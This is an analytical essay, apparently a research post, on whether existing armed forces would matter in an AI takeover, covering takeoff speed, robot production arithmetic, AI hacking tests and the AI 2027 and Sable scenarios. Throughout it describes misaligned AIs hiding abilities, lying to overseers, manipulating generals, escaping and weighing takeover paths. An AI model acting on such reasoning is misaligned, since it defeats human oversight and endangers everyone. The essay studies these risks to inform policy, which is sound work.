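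During the first week, the players' choices depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they wanted to mobilise against an attack on Taiwan, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help in locking down networks, and they could hardly do both. They found steps that made sense in either case, such as protecting military communications and isolating suspect data centres. They thought the government's ability to shut down compromised machines was poor. In one exercise, they realised that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and internet links they would need to organise a response.

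In the exercise the AI announces itself by killing people. A cleverer one would keep quiet, and early alarms would mostly be wrong. Suppose that the chance of a real takeover attempt is 1 in 1,000 each year, and that the warning system catches 99% of real attempts but also raises a false alarm in 2% of ordinary years. The chance that an alarm is real is

(0.001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.02) ≈ 5%

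If shutting everything down costs 30% of a year's output, a government should still do it when the chance of a takeover is only 5%, as long as a takeover would cost more than about six years' output. But it would be wrong about 19 times for every time it was right, and few governments would survive a second mistake. These numbers are only illustrative, but they are a reason to prefer responses that people can reverse, such as cutting the power for a day while engineers look at the system, over a nuclear electromagnetic pulse, which can't be undone.

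Shutting AI down also becomes harder as it spreads. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that economies may come to depend on AI so heavily that switching it off would do too much damage, and that armed forces may be unable to remove it. A general who relies on AI to plan strikes and supplies would have to give it up just when an attack might be coming. If the AI also controls the drones, it can refuse to use them against itself. So ten years of warning could leave a government in a worse position than one year would, unless it uses the time to keep people trained, make equipment work without AI and store clean backups.

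*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends building resilience without trying to slow AI down. Resilience is easier to fund because it is useful in any crisis, but competition will push armies to adopt AI faster than they build substitutes for it.

### When defenders have AI too

Gradualists would answer much of this by saying that the defenders will also have capable AI. It could search networks for intruders, check other systems' work and help officials decide whom to blame. Some players in RAND's exercises wanted AI for cyberdefence for this reason.

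A crude model shows how strong this reply is. Suppose that the rogue AI controls a share *s* of the world's computing power and the defenders control the rest, and that each side's strength is its computing power multiplied by how well it uses it. To match the defenders, the rogue AI must use its computers better by a factor of

(1 − *s*) ÷ *s*

| Share on the rogue AI's side | How much better it must be |
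|---|---|
| 1% | 99 times |
| 10% | 9 times |
| 30% | 2.3 times |
| 50% | No better |

An AI that had escaped onto a few stolen machines would need an enormous advantage to win, but a lead of a few months might be enough if the systems of one large developer joined it. Defenders therefore can't rely on their own AI if it shares the attacker's flaw, and asking a suspect model whether its copies are safe would not protect them.

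The reply also fails if the defenders' AI lags too far behind the laboratories' or isn't ready. The computing power in the table is useful for defence only if somebody can switch it from its normal work within days.

The model also assumes that attack and defence are equally difficult. An AI that releases an engineered disease needs to succeed only once, while the defenders' AI might design a vaccine in a day and then wait months for people to make and distribute it. Matching the attacker's intelligence would not be enough in that case. The balance may be better for defenders in cyberspace, because they own the machines and can disconnect them or restore them from backups. They would need to have chosen and tested a separately trained AI beforehand, and kept a copy where the other systems couldn't reach it.

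## What if AI improves quickly but factories and robots do not?

Many forecasters now expect AI software to advance faster than factories and robots. Software could go from human level to far beyond it in months, while factories and robots take years to catch up. This mixed case doesn't fit the old distinction between fast and gradual takeoffs. The AI might be as capable as the one Yudkowsky imagined, but unless molecular machinery came quickly, it would still need physical labor, and for some time people would supply nearly all of it.

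### Why software could run ahead

A software-only intelligence explosion is rapid progress that comes from AI researchers improving algorithms, without new chip factories. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* explains that one is possible if doubling research effort, with the number of chips fixed, at least doubles the quality of the algorithms. The same chips could then do the work of twice as many AI researchers, who could produce the next doubling. Otherwise, the feedback loop fades. Estimates from past research are uncertain but suggest a good chance that the loop would sustain itself. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) also presents evidence that the loop could overcome diminishing returns.

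Shulman put numbers on this in the first of his two 2023 interviews, which Patel published as *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. Over one period of chip history, computing power per dollar rose a millionfold, or about 20 doublings, while the research effort behind it rose 18-fold, or just over four. For software, he guessed that each doubling takes about 25–35% more effort than the last. Suppose that AIs do all the research and the first doubling takes eight months, which was roughly the pace he assumed for 2023. The AIs are then twice as productive and the next doubling needs about 1.3 times the work, so it takes 65% as long:

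8 + 5.2 + 3.4 + 2.2 + … = 23 months

Yudkowsky's 1996 series had the same form, except that each doubling took half as long as the one before. Shulman expected progress to slow again as software approached the limit of what existing chips could do, but he expected the AI to be "wildly super intelligent" by then. The sum also assumes that a shortage of computing power for experiments doesn't hold the researchers up, which Erdil disputes.

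Software improves faster because a better algorithm can run on every existing chip at once, while a better chip or robot design helps only the chips or robots built afterwards.

### Why factories take longer

Robots could have a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect this loop to start later than the one in software and to run more slowly at first. Physical work is harder to automate because it is more varied, and nobody has a readily available source of data on it comparable to the text on the internet. Robots also take longer to copy than software. A company that trains a powerful model can run millions of copies straight away, but a company that designed a perfect humanoid robot would need years to make millions of them.

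Davidson and Hadshar divide the process into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. People wear cameras and microphones, and AI coaches each of them and plans the work of whole factories. The estimated gain is the product of three rough guesses:

- bringing ordinary workers closer to the best ones, about 2 times
- bringing ordinary firms closer to the best-run ones, about 3 times
- moving people into manual work when nobody needs their thinking any more, about 2 times

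That makes 12, which *The Industrial Explosion* rounds to about 10. The version posted to an online forum puts this tenfold gain "within a few years". Fully autonomous factories come next, where machines make all the parts for more machines, although no single robot copies itself. Nanotechnology, which Yudkowsky's AI would obtain in its first week, comes last, after a long industrial build-up.

The speed of the middle stage depends on how quickly robots can double their own numbers. American manufacturing produces goods each year worth about half as much as its buildings and machines, so if it made only more of those, it would double in size in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could cut that to a year or less.

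They also consider a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of manual work a year, because it works day and night at twice the average pace. It would pay for itself in five months. But today's price includes only a small share of the cost of the factory, which is spread over about ten years. If the robot population doubled every year, the whole cost would have to be recovered in one year. Allowing for this, they still estimate a doubling time of about a year.

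This estimate comes from a self-described rough research note, which gives a doubling time "on the order of a year" in the main text but "a few years" at the end of the appendix. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, also gets roughly a year for a fully automated economy, using standard data on American industry. Both estimates are for a world where AI can already do the thinking and robots can do the physical work. By comparison, the last doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years.

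### Converting car factories

Shulman thought existing industry could shorten the wait for robots. In 2023, manufacturers made a few hundred thousand industrial robots and more than 60 million cars. He estimated that converted car factories could produce enough machinery by weight for a billion human-sized robots a year. The arithmetic works if a car weighs about 1.4 tonnes and a robot 80 kilograms. The United States took several years to convert its civilian industry during the Second World War, without superhuman AI to manage the work.

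Until robots caught up, people would do the physical work. A worker with no training could wear a headset connected to a smartphone and follow an AI's instructions. Shulman expected robots to outnumber human hands and feet in production in less than a year, after which their numbers might double every few months. He thought molecular machinery was possible but did not rely on it for this estimate.

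But weight is probably the wrong measure. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, the tightest limit is on high-precision reducers, the gear units that turn a motor's fast spin into the slow, accurate movement of a joint. Current supplies would allow about 500,000 humanoids a year, one two-thousandth of Shulman's billion. Both estimates can be right, since Shulman was describing converted factories and Epoch is describing today's suppliers. Getting from Epoch's figure to Shulman's would require someone to build more gear plants, which is the kind of dependence on outside suppliers that Hanson stressed in 2008.

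### How long would a million robots take?

Epoch's ceiling is about 30 times current output, so manufacturers now make roughly 17,000 humanoids a year. Take a force of one million, somewhat fewer than the 1.3 million people on active duty in the American armed forces. If output doubles every year, factories make 17,000 robots in the first year, then 34,000, 68,000, 136,000, 272,000 and 544,000, which adds up to 1.07 million after six years. In general,

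robots built = output in the first period × (2ⁿ − 1)

where *n* is the number of doubling periods. Ignoring breakdowns, this gives:

| Output doubles every | One million robots | Ten million robots |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years (the current rate) | 13 years | 23 years |
| 1 year | 6 years | 9 years |
| 6 months | 3.4 years | 5 years |
| 3 months | 2 years | 2.8 years |

Even if output doubled every year, it would be above Epoch's ceiling by the sixth year, so that row already assumes new gear plants. If manufacturers reached the ceiling tomorrow and stayed there, they would need two years to build a million robots and twenty years to build ten million.

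Starting from 17,000 robots a year is a pessimistic assumption, because a converted car industry would start much higher. But converting the factories takes time, and so does moving the robots to where they can be useful.

### What an AI without enough robots could use

Suppose that in 2028 AI becomes far better than any human at planning, hacking and persuasion, but a million humanoid robots are still several years away. To gain physical power sooner, the AI would have to use things that already exist. Shulman expected the fastest physical effects to come from machines that AI can already operate. His examples were cars and factory robots, but armed forces own many of the most powerful such machines, including drones, missiles and ships with computerised weapons.

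Unlike car factories, armed forces also have many people trained to carry out orders they receive by screen or radio. If workers can do physical work for an AI, so can soldiers. The AI doesn't need to command them openly, because a general who adopts its plan can give the orders.

A fast takeoff in software could therefore make existing armies more important, because they would be the physical power available soonest. This would last longer if robots improve more slowly. Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*, an interview with Binder, also covers the link between physical output and hard power, and why competition makes it hard for any country to limit its growth.

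An AI could also pay people or threaten them with an engineered disease, as in Shulman's later account, and neither requires many machines. But an AI that killed most people before it had robots would lose the workers who keep its power stations running. Until it has robots, it mostly needs to be left alone, and an army would help with that. Foreign governments would hesitate to bomb a data centre that a nuclear-armed state was protecting, and critics at home would be opposing part of the national defence.

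The AI could also stay hidden until there were enough robots. The delay would do it little harm if no one suspected it and no rival AI was catching up, but the risks Shulman pointed out, discovery and replacement, grow with every year it waits. An AI would be safer waiting under an army's protection than on stolen servers.

Soldiers could still refuse orders, and commanders could stop trusting the AI. But persuading a few hundred officials over several months looks a lot quicker than building a million robots.

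One state might also be strong in AI and another in industry. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to build advanced AI and still achieve industrial dominance. A state with plenty of factories and second-rate AI would be an attractive partner for an advanced AI that lacked factories.

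### The story in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, is the most detailed scenario of this kind. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates coding early in 2027, and China steals one of its models. By June, OpenBrain is using 6% of its computing power to run 250,000 copies of a newer model. Its algorithms improve ten times as fast, but overall progress is only about five times as fast because new chips, which normally account for half the progress, still arrive at the usual rate.

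The armed forces come into the story in August, when American defence officials wonder whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent defenceless against cyberattack, and whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. American companies together have 70% of the world's computing power, including OpenBrain's 20%, while China has 10%. The leading Chinese project is two months behind. Its AIs speed up research tenfold and the American ones 25-fold, so the gap is likely to grow.

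The President asks whether it is safe to put these systems into military command networks. OpenBrain replies that extensive tests show they are fully obedient. The Pentagon draws up a plan to strike Chinese data centres if America's lead is in danger. A much smaller group plans for a rogue AI, and worries mainly that it would escape and seek protection from a foreign adversary.

Researchers then catch OpenBrain's AI lying about research that could have exposed its misalignment, and the news leaks. A few company leaders and senior defence officials must choose between carrying on and going back to a weaker model. The evidence is frightening but speculative, China is only months behind, and the people deciding would lose a lot of power by slowing down.

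In the "race" ending, they carry on. The AI does extremely well in tests, so the government deploys it throughout the military and among policymakers. The AI keeps citing the race with China as a reason to extend its role, which is easy because leaders already wanted to extend it. People who object lose credibility. The United States then uses the AI to industrialise rapidly and build robots, and once there are enough robots, the AI kills everyone with a biological weapon.

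In this version, American forces accept the AI but never fight for it. Once they accept it, the government depends on it and is very unlikely to shut it down. The AI needs robots to replace human workers, not to conquer anyone, which explains why it doesn't attack in 2027, even though it could already outthink every government.

The other ending also depends on what states do. The United States merges its leading AI projects, brings in outside researchers, and switches to a design whose reasoning people can read. This produces a superintelligence that obeys a small committee of company leaders and officials. China's AI is misaligned but weaker, and it agrees to cooperate in return for a share of the resources of deep space. No side has to win a war in this ending, though readers may still be uneasy about a committee running the world.

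### Doubts about its pace

Robots are the weakest part of the timetable. To do without people, an AI would need machines to run mines, power stations, chip plants and transport. If ten million humanoids were enough, which seems low, reaching that number by doubling today's output every year would take about nine years. A "fast robot buildup" would require either output that doubles every few months almost from the start, which Shulman thought possible, or a very quick conversion of other industries to making robots.

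Most criticism of *AI 2027* has been about software. A reviewer in Inference Magazine questioned how much benchmark results reveal about real software engineering. The scenario relies on measurements of the length of task that AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate, which was doubling about every seven months. But programmers seemed to prefer one model to another that scored better on tests. The scenario's forecast does adjust for the gap between benchmark results and real-world usefulness.

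The forecasters have changed their dates several times. In a note added to *AI 2027* in July 2025, they made their median for a "superhuman coder" a year and a half later. In another note, from December 2025, they explained that factors outside the main model had already pushed some medians later, and gave Lifland's median as 2030. By November 2026, they thought AI's contribution to research was ahead of the scenario.

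If superhuman AI took three more years to arrive, factories would by then be making roughly twice as many humanoids a year, at the current rate of growth. Armies would also have three more years to buy drones and connect AI to them. Slower software progress therefore doesn't clearly make existing forces less useful to a misaligned AI.

### How good were robots by the end of 2026?

Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs AI benchmarks, tested whether general-purpose language models could control a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, 2026). Each model practised each of ten tasks five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then tried the task in ten new scenes.

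GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra always succeeded at playing a given tune on a toy piano, doing sums on an abacus and fitting parts on a conveyor. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher in 90 attempts, and no attempt ended with any laundry in the washing machine. Robots that fail at these household tasks are a long way from being able to maintain a fighter jet.

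Progress in robotics has become much faster. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and then to 43% in the next three months. General language models now rank first and second, ahead of any system designed specifically for robots. Playground, whose business is robot evaluation, concedes that robots are still slow and that most real-world tasks remain unsolved. If this pace holds, the quality of the control software may soon matter less than the number of robots.

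Forecasters have been wrong about robots for a long time. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) quotes a Wall Street analyst who in 1983 thought the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who in 2005 expected one in every household by 2020.

The researchers' own experiments are more worrying for armies. They gave Claude models six everyday situations, first in writing and then through a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing, but Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations when it controlled the robot. The researchers chose situations likely to produce failures, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use. But an officer who judges an AI by its written answers could badly overestimate how safely it will operate a machine.

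### Could AI hack its way into military systems?

AI has improved faster at hacking than at handling laundry. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network run by Britain's AI Security Institute. AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the institute's November tests of newer models on a much harder network. That network had stronger security controls, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in.

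Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the institute spent five months building the network with a security firm. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. At that price, attacks on a hundred similar networks would cost about $17,000. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the test to last much longer.

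The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave them a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that there was also no security team watching. Real defenders could notice an intruder during those 15 hours and disconnect the machines it was using.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from another company, Irregular, found clearer limits in tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, up from 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any "Elite" challenges.

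Some machinery is easier to reach over a network than people assume. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports on tests by the consulting firm Booz Allen in an isolated laboratory. Starting from a breach at the edge of the network, AI agents reached the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes and moved physical equipment within minutes. A study by the security company Forescout found that only 13% of industrial network segments were fully isolated (Kovacs, 2026, *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated*).

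All of these systems were civilian or simulated, and military systems vary widely. The American system that passes orders to nuclear forces used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019, and people still have to turn keys to launch a missile. At the other extreme, armed forces buy electricity, fuel and transport from ordinary companies whose networks probably resemble the ones in these tests.

An AI with the skills of late 2026 could have a better chance of disrupting an army than of commanding one. It might delay a deployment by days by cutting power to a port, but to direct a fleet of drones it would need the right keys, working links to each aircraft, and crews who kept fuelling and arming them without asking questions. An AI that the armed forces had installed themselves would start with much of this, so military adoption may matter more than hacking skill.

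## Was speed the real reason armies seemed irrelevant, or was it the expected gap in ability?

An AI that has to win over generals or wait for robots is a long way from the one in Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, which had no use for an army and little to fear from one. That older picture needs four premises, and a fast takeoff is only one of them:

- speed: the takeoff lasts weeks at most
- locality: one system outgrows the rest of the world
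- concealment: the AI can hide its preparations
- independence: the AI can gain physical power without human industry

The four premises are easy to confuse with one another because, in the story of a program improving itself in a basement, they all come true in the same week. Dropping each premise in turn while keeping the other three gives some idea of which ones made armies seem irrelevant.

### Dropping one premise at a time

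Suppose the takeoff is gradual. One project pulls ahead over five years, and its AI hides its plans and eventually gets its own molecular factories. Armies have plenty of time to act but do nothing, because they don't know about the threat. The extra time helps only by giving the secret more chances to get out. If there is a 2% chance each month that somebody discovers the plot, the chance of discovery is about 0.5% over one week and 70% over five years. The AI also has little need of armies, though it might use any drones that states had automated in the meantime.

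If takeoff is fast but not local, many AIs take off in the same week. Human armies are still too slow to stop a misaligned AI, and the only forces quick enough belong to other AIs, which may also be misaligned. Existing weapons become slightly more useful to an attacker, because an AI a day ahead of its rivals might fire a state's missiles at their data centres rather than wait a week for its own machinery.

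If the AI in the 2008 story couldn't hide, armies would matter for defence immediately, because a missile can reach its target in about half an hour and the AI waits about a week for its proteins. The AI wouldn't want to use the missiles, but it would have to disable them. Even so, detecting the AI may not be enough to stop it. *Can't we just unplug it?* lists properties that make an AI hard to switch off, including rapid gains in power and people's dependence on it, and argues that any one of them can be sufficient if it is strong enough.

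If the AI is not independent of people, it still needs them to run power stations and chip plants, as in the mixed case where software advances faster than factories. Armed forces are then the largest source of physical force within its reach. They also matter more as a defence, because an AI that needs people for years has to avoid alarming them for that long.

| Premise dropped | Armies as a defence | Armies as an instrument |
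|---|---|---|
| None | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Speed | Useful if somebody discovers the plan | Convenient at most |
| Locality | Too slow | Of some use against rival AIs |
| Concealment | Useful while the AI is in one place | Something to disable, not to use |
| Independence | Useful if the AI slips up while it waits | Very useful |

Speed does less work here than its place in the old debates would suggest. Independence does the most.

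The four premises also depend on one another through a gap in ability. Speed and locality are ways for an AI to become far more capable than everybody else, and only an AI that far ahead could manage concealment and independence. If the gap can open in some other way, the argument does not need speed. Thousands of AIs that advanced together and left people behind over ten years would be just as far ahead of a human army as a single AI that did so in a week.

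The gap is open to doubt. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* includes the objection that superhuman AI may not be superior enough to overpower humanity, which is close to Ernest Davis's point about elephants and mice. Even a wide gap might not bring independence quickly if the AI lacks measurements and machines rather than ideas.

### "AGI Ruin" and the argument from ability

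Yudkowsky relies on the gap more openly in his later writing. *AGI Ruin* (2022) is a numbered list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. The second item, which is about power, doesn't mention how long a takeoff lasts. Yudkowsky argues that a sufficiently capable system with any "medium-bandwidth channel of causal influence" on the world, such as an internet connection, would not find it difficult to gain overpowering capabilities that don't depend on human infrastructure.

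Yudkowsky again uses the example of mail-order proteins. In this version, the first crude factory builds bacteria-like machines that live on sunlight and air, spread around the world on the jet stream, hide in people's blood and strike on a timer. He calls this a lower bound on what a powerful mind could do, so refuting the chemistry wouldn't refute his conclusion. This is a reasonable way to argue about a smarter opponent, but it makes the claim very hard to test, because if the example fails, the claim rests only on confidence that some other route would work.

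Yudkowsky raises time in the first item, noting that AlphaZero, a game-playing program, surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. He concludes that events won't naturally happen at a pace that lets people react. However, he no longer assumes extreme locality, and guesses that two years after the leading project could destroy the world, five others could too.

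Yudkowsky's list of systems too dangerous to get wrong also includes one that needs no chemistry. This system is smart enough to treat humans as "manipulable machinery", provided it can communicate with them. It could use an army by manipulating the generals.

AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might...* objects to Yudkowsky's image of everybody on Earth falling over dead in the same second. (TAI means transformative AI.) It argues that an AI that did this to a society like today's would defeat humans but probably doom itself, since it would still depend on human industry. The objection doesn't apply to Yudkowsky's AI, which has self-copying machines by then, but it does apply to any brilliant AI that lacks them.

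People disagree about how much the older argument depended on speed. One commenter in *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* calls the 2008 chapter "expressly ambivalent about takeoff speed" and says it emphasizes being ready for the fastest plausible case. Another recalls spending a lot of time on these writings and coming away expecting an AI to improve itself within days or months, before anything comparable existed. Both readings are understandable, because the chapter's advice doesn't depend on a fast takeoff but most of its examples involve one.

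### Sable and its use of institutions

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and MIRI president Nate Soares, drops more of the old premises. In its extinction story, a fictional company called Galvanic trains a model called Sable. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes for a video adaptation, collects passages from the story. Sable thinks on 200,000 chips for sixteen hours, which the book equates to about fourteen thousand years of human thought. Galvanic gives it math problems that include the Riemann hypothesis. Sable could prove the hypothesis but doesn't, because that would attract attention.

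Sable's next steps are surprisingly ordinary. It breaks into Galvanic's systems and replaces the company's smaller commercial model, Sable-mini, with a version that suits its purposes. According to SuperSummary's guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a pandemic follows, and human institutions come to rely on Sable-mini for cures. The shortage of workers ends people's resistance to automation, and factories start making androids.

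So Sable does use existing institutions, but only those that treat the sick and hire workers, and none of these steps needs an army. Sable does need human labour until the androids arrive, which is a large concession compared with the 2008 scenario, where the AI needed little more than a courier. Sable doesn't need a runaway takeoff either. Vaniver (2025) points out in *More Was Possible* that Sable considers improving itself rapidly but decides against it because it hasn't solved its own alignment problem, so a smarter successor might not share its goals.

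Armed forces are mostly in the background of Yudkowsky and Soares's story. They write that a superintelligent adversary "will not offer a fair fight". They also say they could have told the story with thousands of superhuman AIs around the world, all waiting for the day "when a change of strategy would be militarily successful". Those AIs would be making a military calculation, one in which human armies lose. States also appear earlier, in a possible turn of events where officials in a president's office argue about whether to build a smarter AI before other countries do. The cautious side prevails, but more reckless people then run a copy that foreign spies have stolen.

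The book's website goes further in *Why did you pick this setup?*, which describes several other ways the story could begin. In one of them, there is never a breakthrough. AI spreads gradually through the economy, people patch its misbehaviour, and everything is mostly fine until one day coordinated AIs could take control from humanity if they tried. This scenario is nearly the same as the one Christiano described in 2021.

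### Does the book still need a sudden jump?

*More Was Possible* (2025), Clara Collier's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in the magazine Asterisk, argues that the book's claim that humanity gets only one try at aligning a superintelligence depends on a fast takeoff. Collier argues that if AI improves continuously, people can learn from a series of failures, and that Yudkowsky and Soares hardly defend the assumption of a fast takeoff. Collier reports that Yudkowsky denies depending on one, and disagrees with him.

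Max Harms, a novelist who also works on alignment, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that the scenario deliberately uses AIs that can't improve themselves much, to show that the argument works without an intelligence explosion. Harms compared the problem to deflecting an asteroid that astronomers have found late. Engineers' extensive knowledge of spacecraft is relevant, but they still get only one attempt. Collier then conceded that the review's wording had been too extreme, but still maintained that the book's argument needs a radical discontinuity between the first dangerous AI and the systems before it.

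Another comment in *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* suggests how steady progress could still produce something like a discontinuity. Suppose AI is harmless below zero on some scale, starts at −50, and climbs one point a month. For just over four years, every new system looks safe and everyone's safety methods seem to work. Then the danger starts to rise, although the pace has not changed.

Harms seems right that gradual progress would still be dangerous, since people could lose control of AI even after years of watching it grow steadily stronger. But Collier seems right to doubt that doom is nearly certain. Over those years some AIs would probably try to take over too early and fail, and officials who had seen that would be harder to surprise. Anyone who thinks doom is nearly certain has to explain why such failures would never happen or never help.

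### A defence of the sudden, local takeoff

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the brain for clues about future AI, also still expects a fast and local takeoff. *Foom & Doom* (2025) argues that superintelligence will come from a different, more brain-like kind of AI than today's language models. Byrnes guesses that once this kind of AI does anything impressive, superintelligence might be 0 to 30 person-years of research away. A hundred people could do 30 person-years of work in under four months. *AI 2027* assumes millions of person-years.

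Byrnes also expects such an AI to need very little hardware, perhaps one chip for each human-level mind. This is about the worst case for armed forces, because the dangerous project would run in a building nobody was monitoring while satellites watched enormous data centres. But this scenario depends on an algorithm that nobody has found yet, and language models have kept improving in the meantime.

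Even so, Byrnes doesn't think a takeover requires nanotechnology. In a discussion after the essay came out, he thought that even if nanotechnology were impossible, a superintelligence could still earn or steal a great deal of money and break into nearly every computer within days or weeks. It could then hire, bribe, trick or threaten people, mainly to get them to release new pandemics and stop anyone from building a rival. Afterwards, a single chip with a solar panel and a couple of robots could start rebuilding from scavenged parts.

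Byrnes's opponent in that exchange objected that the robots and chips would stop working within weeks or months without human industry. Byrnes replied that solar panels last thirty years and robots can repair one another. The opponent answered that electricity grids would collapse within days, and that automating enough of the economy to replace people takes considerable time. Both sides made the question sound more settled than it is. Going from two robots to a million takes 19 doublings. If each doubling takes a year, the AI finishes about a decade before the panels wear out. If each takes two years, it needs 38 years, and the panels wear out first unless it has learned to make new ones.

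An AI would take an enormous risk if it killed its workforce based on a calculation like that. If it kept people alive instead, governments with armed forces would be the organisations best equipped to prevent rival projects.

### What would happen first

In his reply to Yudkowsky, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano agrees that humanity would have very little chance of keeping meaningful control if incredibly powerful misaligned AIs were running on a server farm, and that a takeover might well look like an abrupt coup. Neither man believes that an army could beat a sufficiently capable AI.

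They disagree about whether that AI would be the first dangerous one. Christiano expects that before any AI can overpower people with nanotechnology, earlier systems will either radically advance human research or "kill humans in more boring ways". He doesn't list these ways, but they would surely include captured weapons.

This argument makes speed important again. Suppose, purely for illustration, that inventing self-copying machines takes ten times as much ability as capturing an automated army, and that ability grows by a factor *g* each year. The time that AIs spend between the two levels is

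log 10 ÷ log *g* years

If ability triples every year, the army is the best tool available for 2.1 years. If ability doubles every day, that period lasts a little over three days. A wide enough gap in ability makes armies irrelevant at any pace, but the pace determines how long the world spends with a narrower gap. Early writers could skip that period because they expected it to be so short. The calculation assumes that capturing an army is easier for an AI than doing without one. Yudkowsky could reply that an AI able to outwit a whole command structure is probably close to being able to do without an army.

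Christiano may now expect a shorter interval than he used to. According to another commenter in *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, Christiano recently gave only a 40% chance that takeoff would be slow by his own test.

Christiano also doubts the concealment premise. AI companies constantly train their systems to do impressive things, and training weeds out systems that hold back. He argues that before an AI can build nanotechnology, an earlier one will have openly done something slightly less impressive. Sable holds back on the Riemann hypothesis, but when real models reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, the companies that trained them announced it. That fits Christiano's expectation, although one open success can't show that models aren't hiding other abilities.

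### When takeover isn't easy

In his 2024 essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers the same gap from the AI's side. He observes that the classic analyses, including Bostrom's and much of Yudkowsky's, rely heavily on the assumption that some AIs will be able to take over very easily, with a very high chance of success, by a wide variety of paths. If that is true, almost any AI with long-term goals has a reason to take over, but if it isn't, the AI has to weigh whether to try. Kraus (2025), reviewing the Yudkowsky and Soares book for Lawfare in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, also treats it as an open question whether a misaligned AI would succeed.

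Most of what Carlsmith wants weighed is already in Shulman's comparison: the chance of success *P*, the values of success *S* and failure *F*, and the value *C* of continuing to cooperate. Carlsmith adds how much the AI objects to the things it would have to do along the way. Call that cost *H*. The AI then attacks if

P × S + (1 − P) × F − H > C

Let success be worth 100, failure 0 and cooperation 20, and suppose that training has given the AI a strong dislike of hacking and lying. The other numbers are invented:

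| Path to takeover | P | H | Value of trying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack into an army's weapons | 70% | 60 | 10 |
| Deceive the generals | 60% | 45 | 15 |
| Stop obeying, in an army it already runs | 60% | 10 | 50 |

The AI leaves the first two alone because cooperation is worth more. It takes the third, which involves little hacking or lying. The third uses force, which its employers have trained it to use every day.

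The variety of paths to takeover matters because training an AI to dislike certain methods protects people only if every workable path uses one of those methods. A vastly superior AI would always have another path. A weaker AI may have only a few, and people could hope to block them all, but automating an army adds one that is unusually hard to block. Carlsmith thinks these weaker AIs deserve much more attention than they have had, partly because they could help with research on making their successors safe.

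### What each view implies for limits on military AI

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, limits on military AI are close to a distraction, because a ban on autonomous drones wouldn't hinder an AI that can invent its own weapons. They want to stop anyone from building such an AI. According to Collier, they propose that nobody should own more than eight of the most powerful chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Eight chips would cost $240,000 at the $30,000 each that Harms quotes from the book's online supplement, while the largest training runs use tens of thousands. Collier says more mainstream AI safety organisations think governments couldn't carry out such a policy, and that it would wreck the global economy if they did. Harms can't see how monitoring chips would do that.

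Yudkowsky, the writer most associated with the idea that armies are useless against AI, relies on them to keep superintelligence from being built. In a 2023 essay for Time, he wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Byrnes's forecast would undermine this plan, since eight human-level minds might run on only eight chips.

Some military thinkers share the pessimism about armies. Zweibelson (2026) argues in *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Marine Corps University Press) that conventional strategic and military frameworks can neither contain nor manage an AI that exceeds human ability.

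Christiano is sceptical of relying on military limits for a different reason. He accepts that letting AI control killer robots could bring a coup forward. But he thinks the difference in timing between a world where AI controls everything, including robots, and one where it only does research is less than a year.

That estimate looks too short if factories lag behind software. Building a million humanoid robots could take six years even if output doubled annually, and an AI without them would benefit greatly from having an automated army. Even a single year could matter a lot if AI is speeding up safety research.

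By Carlsmith's reasoning, limits are worthwhile because they remove a path to takeover while there are still few. But they address only part of the risk. If 40% of the total risk of takeover comes from AIs that would need existing forces, limits that halved that part would reduce the total by a fifth. The drawback is what a country loses by holding back when its rivals don't, so such limits probably have to be mutual.

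### Superintelligence before the robot armies?

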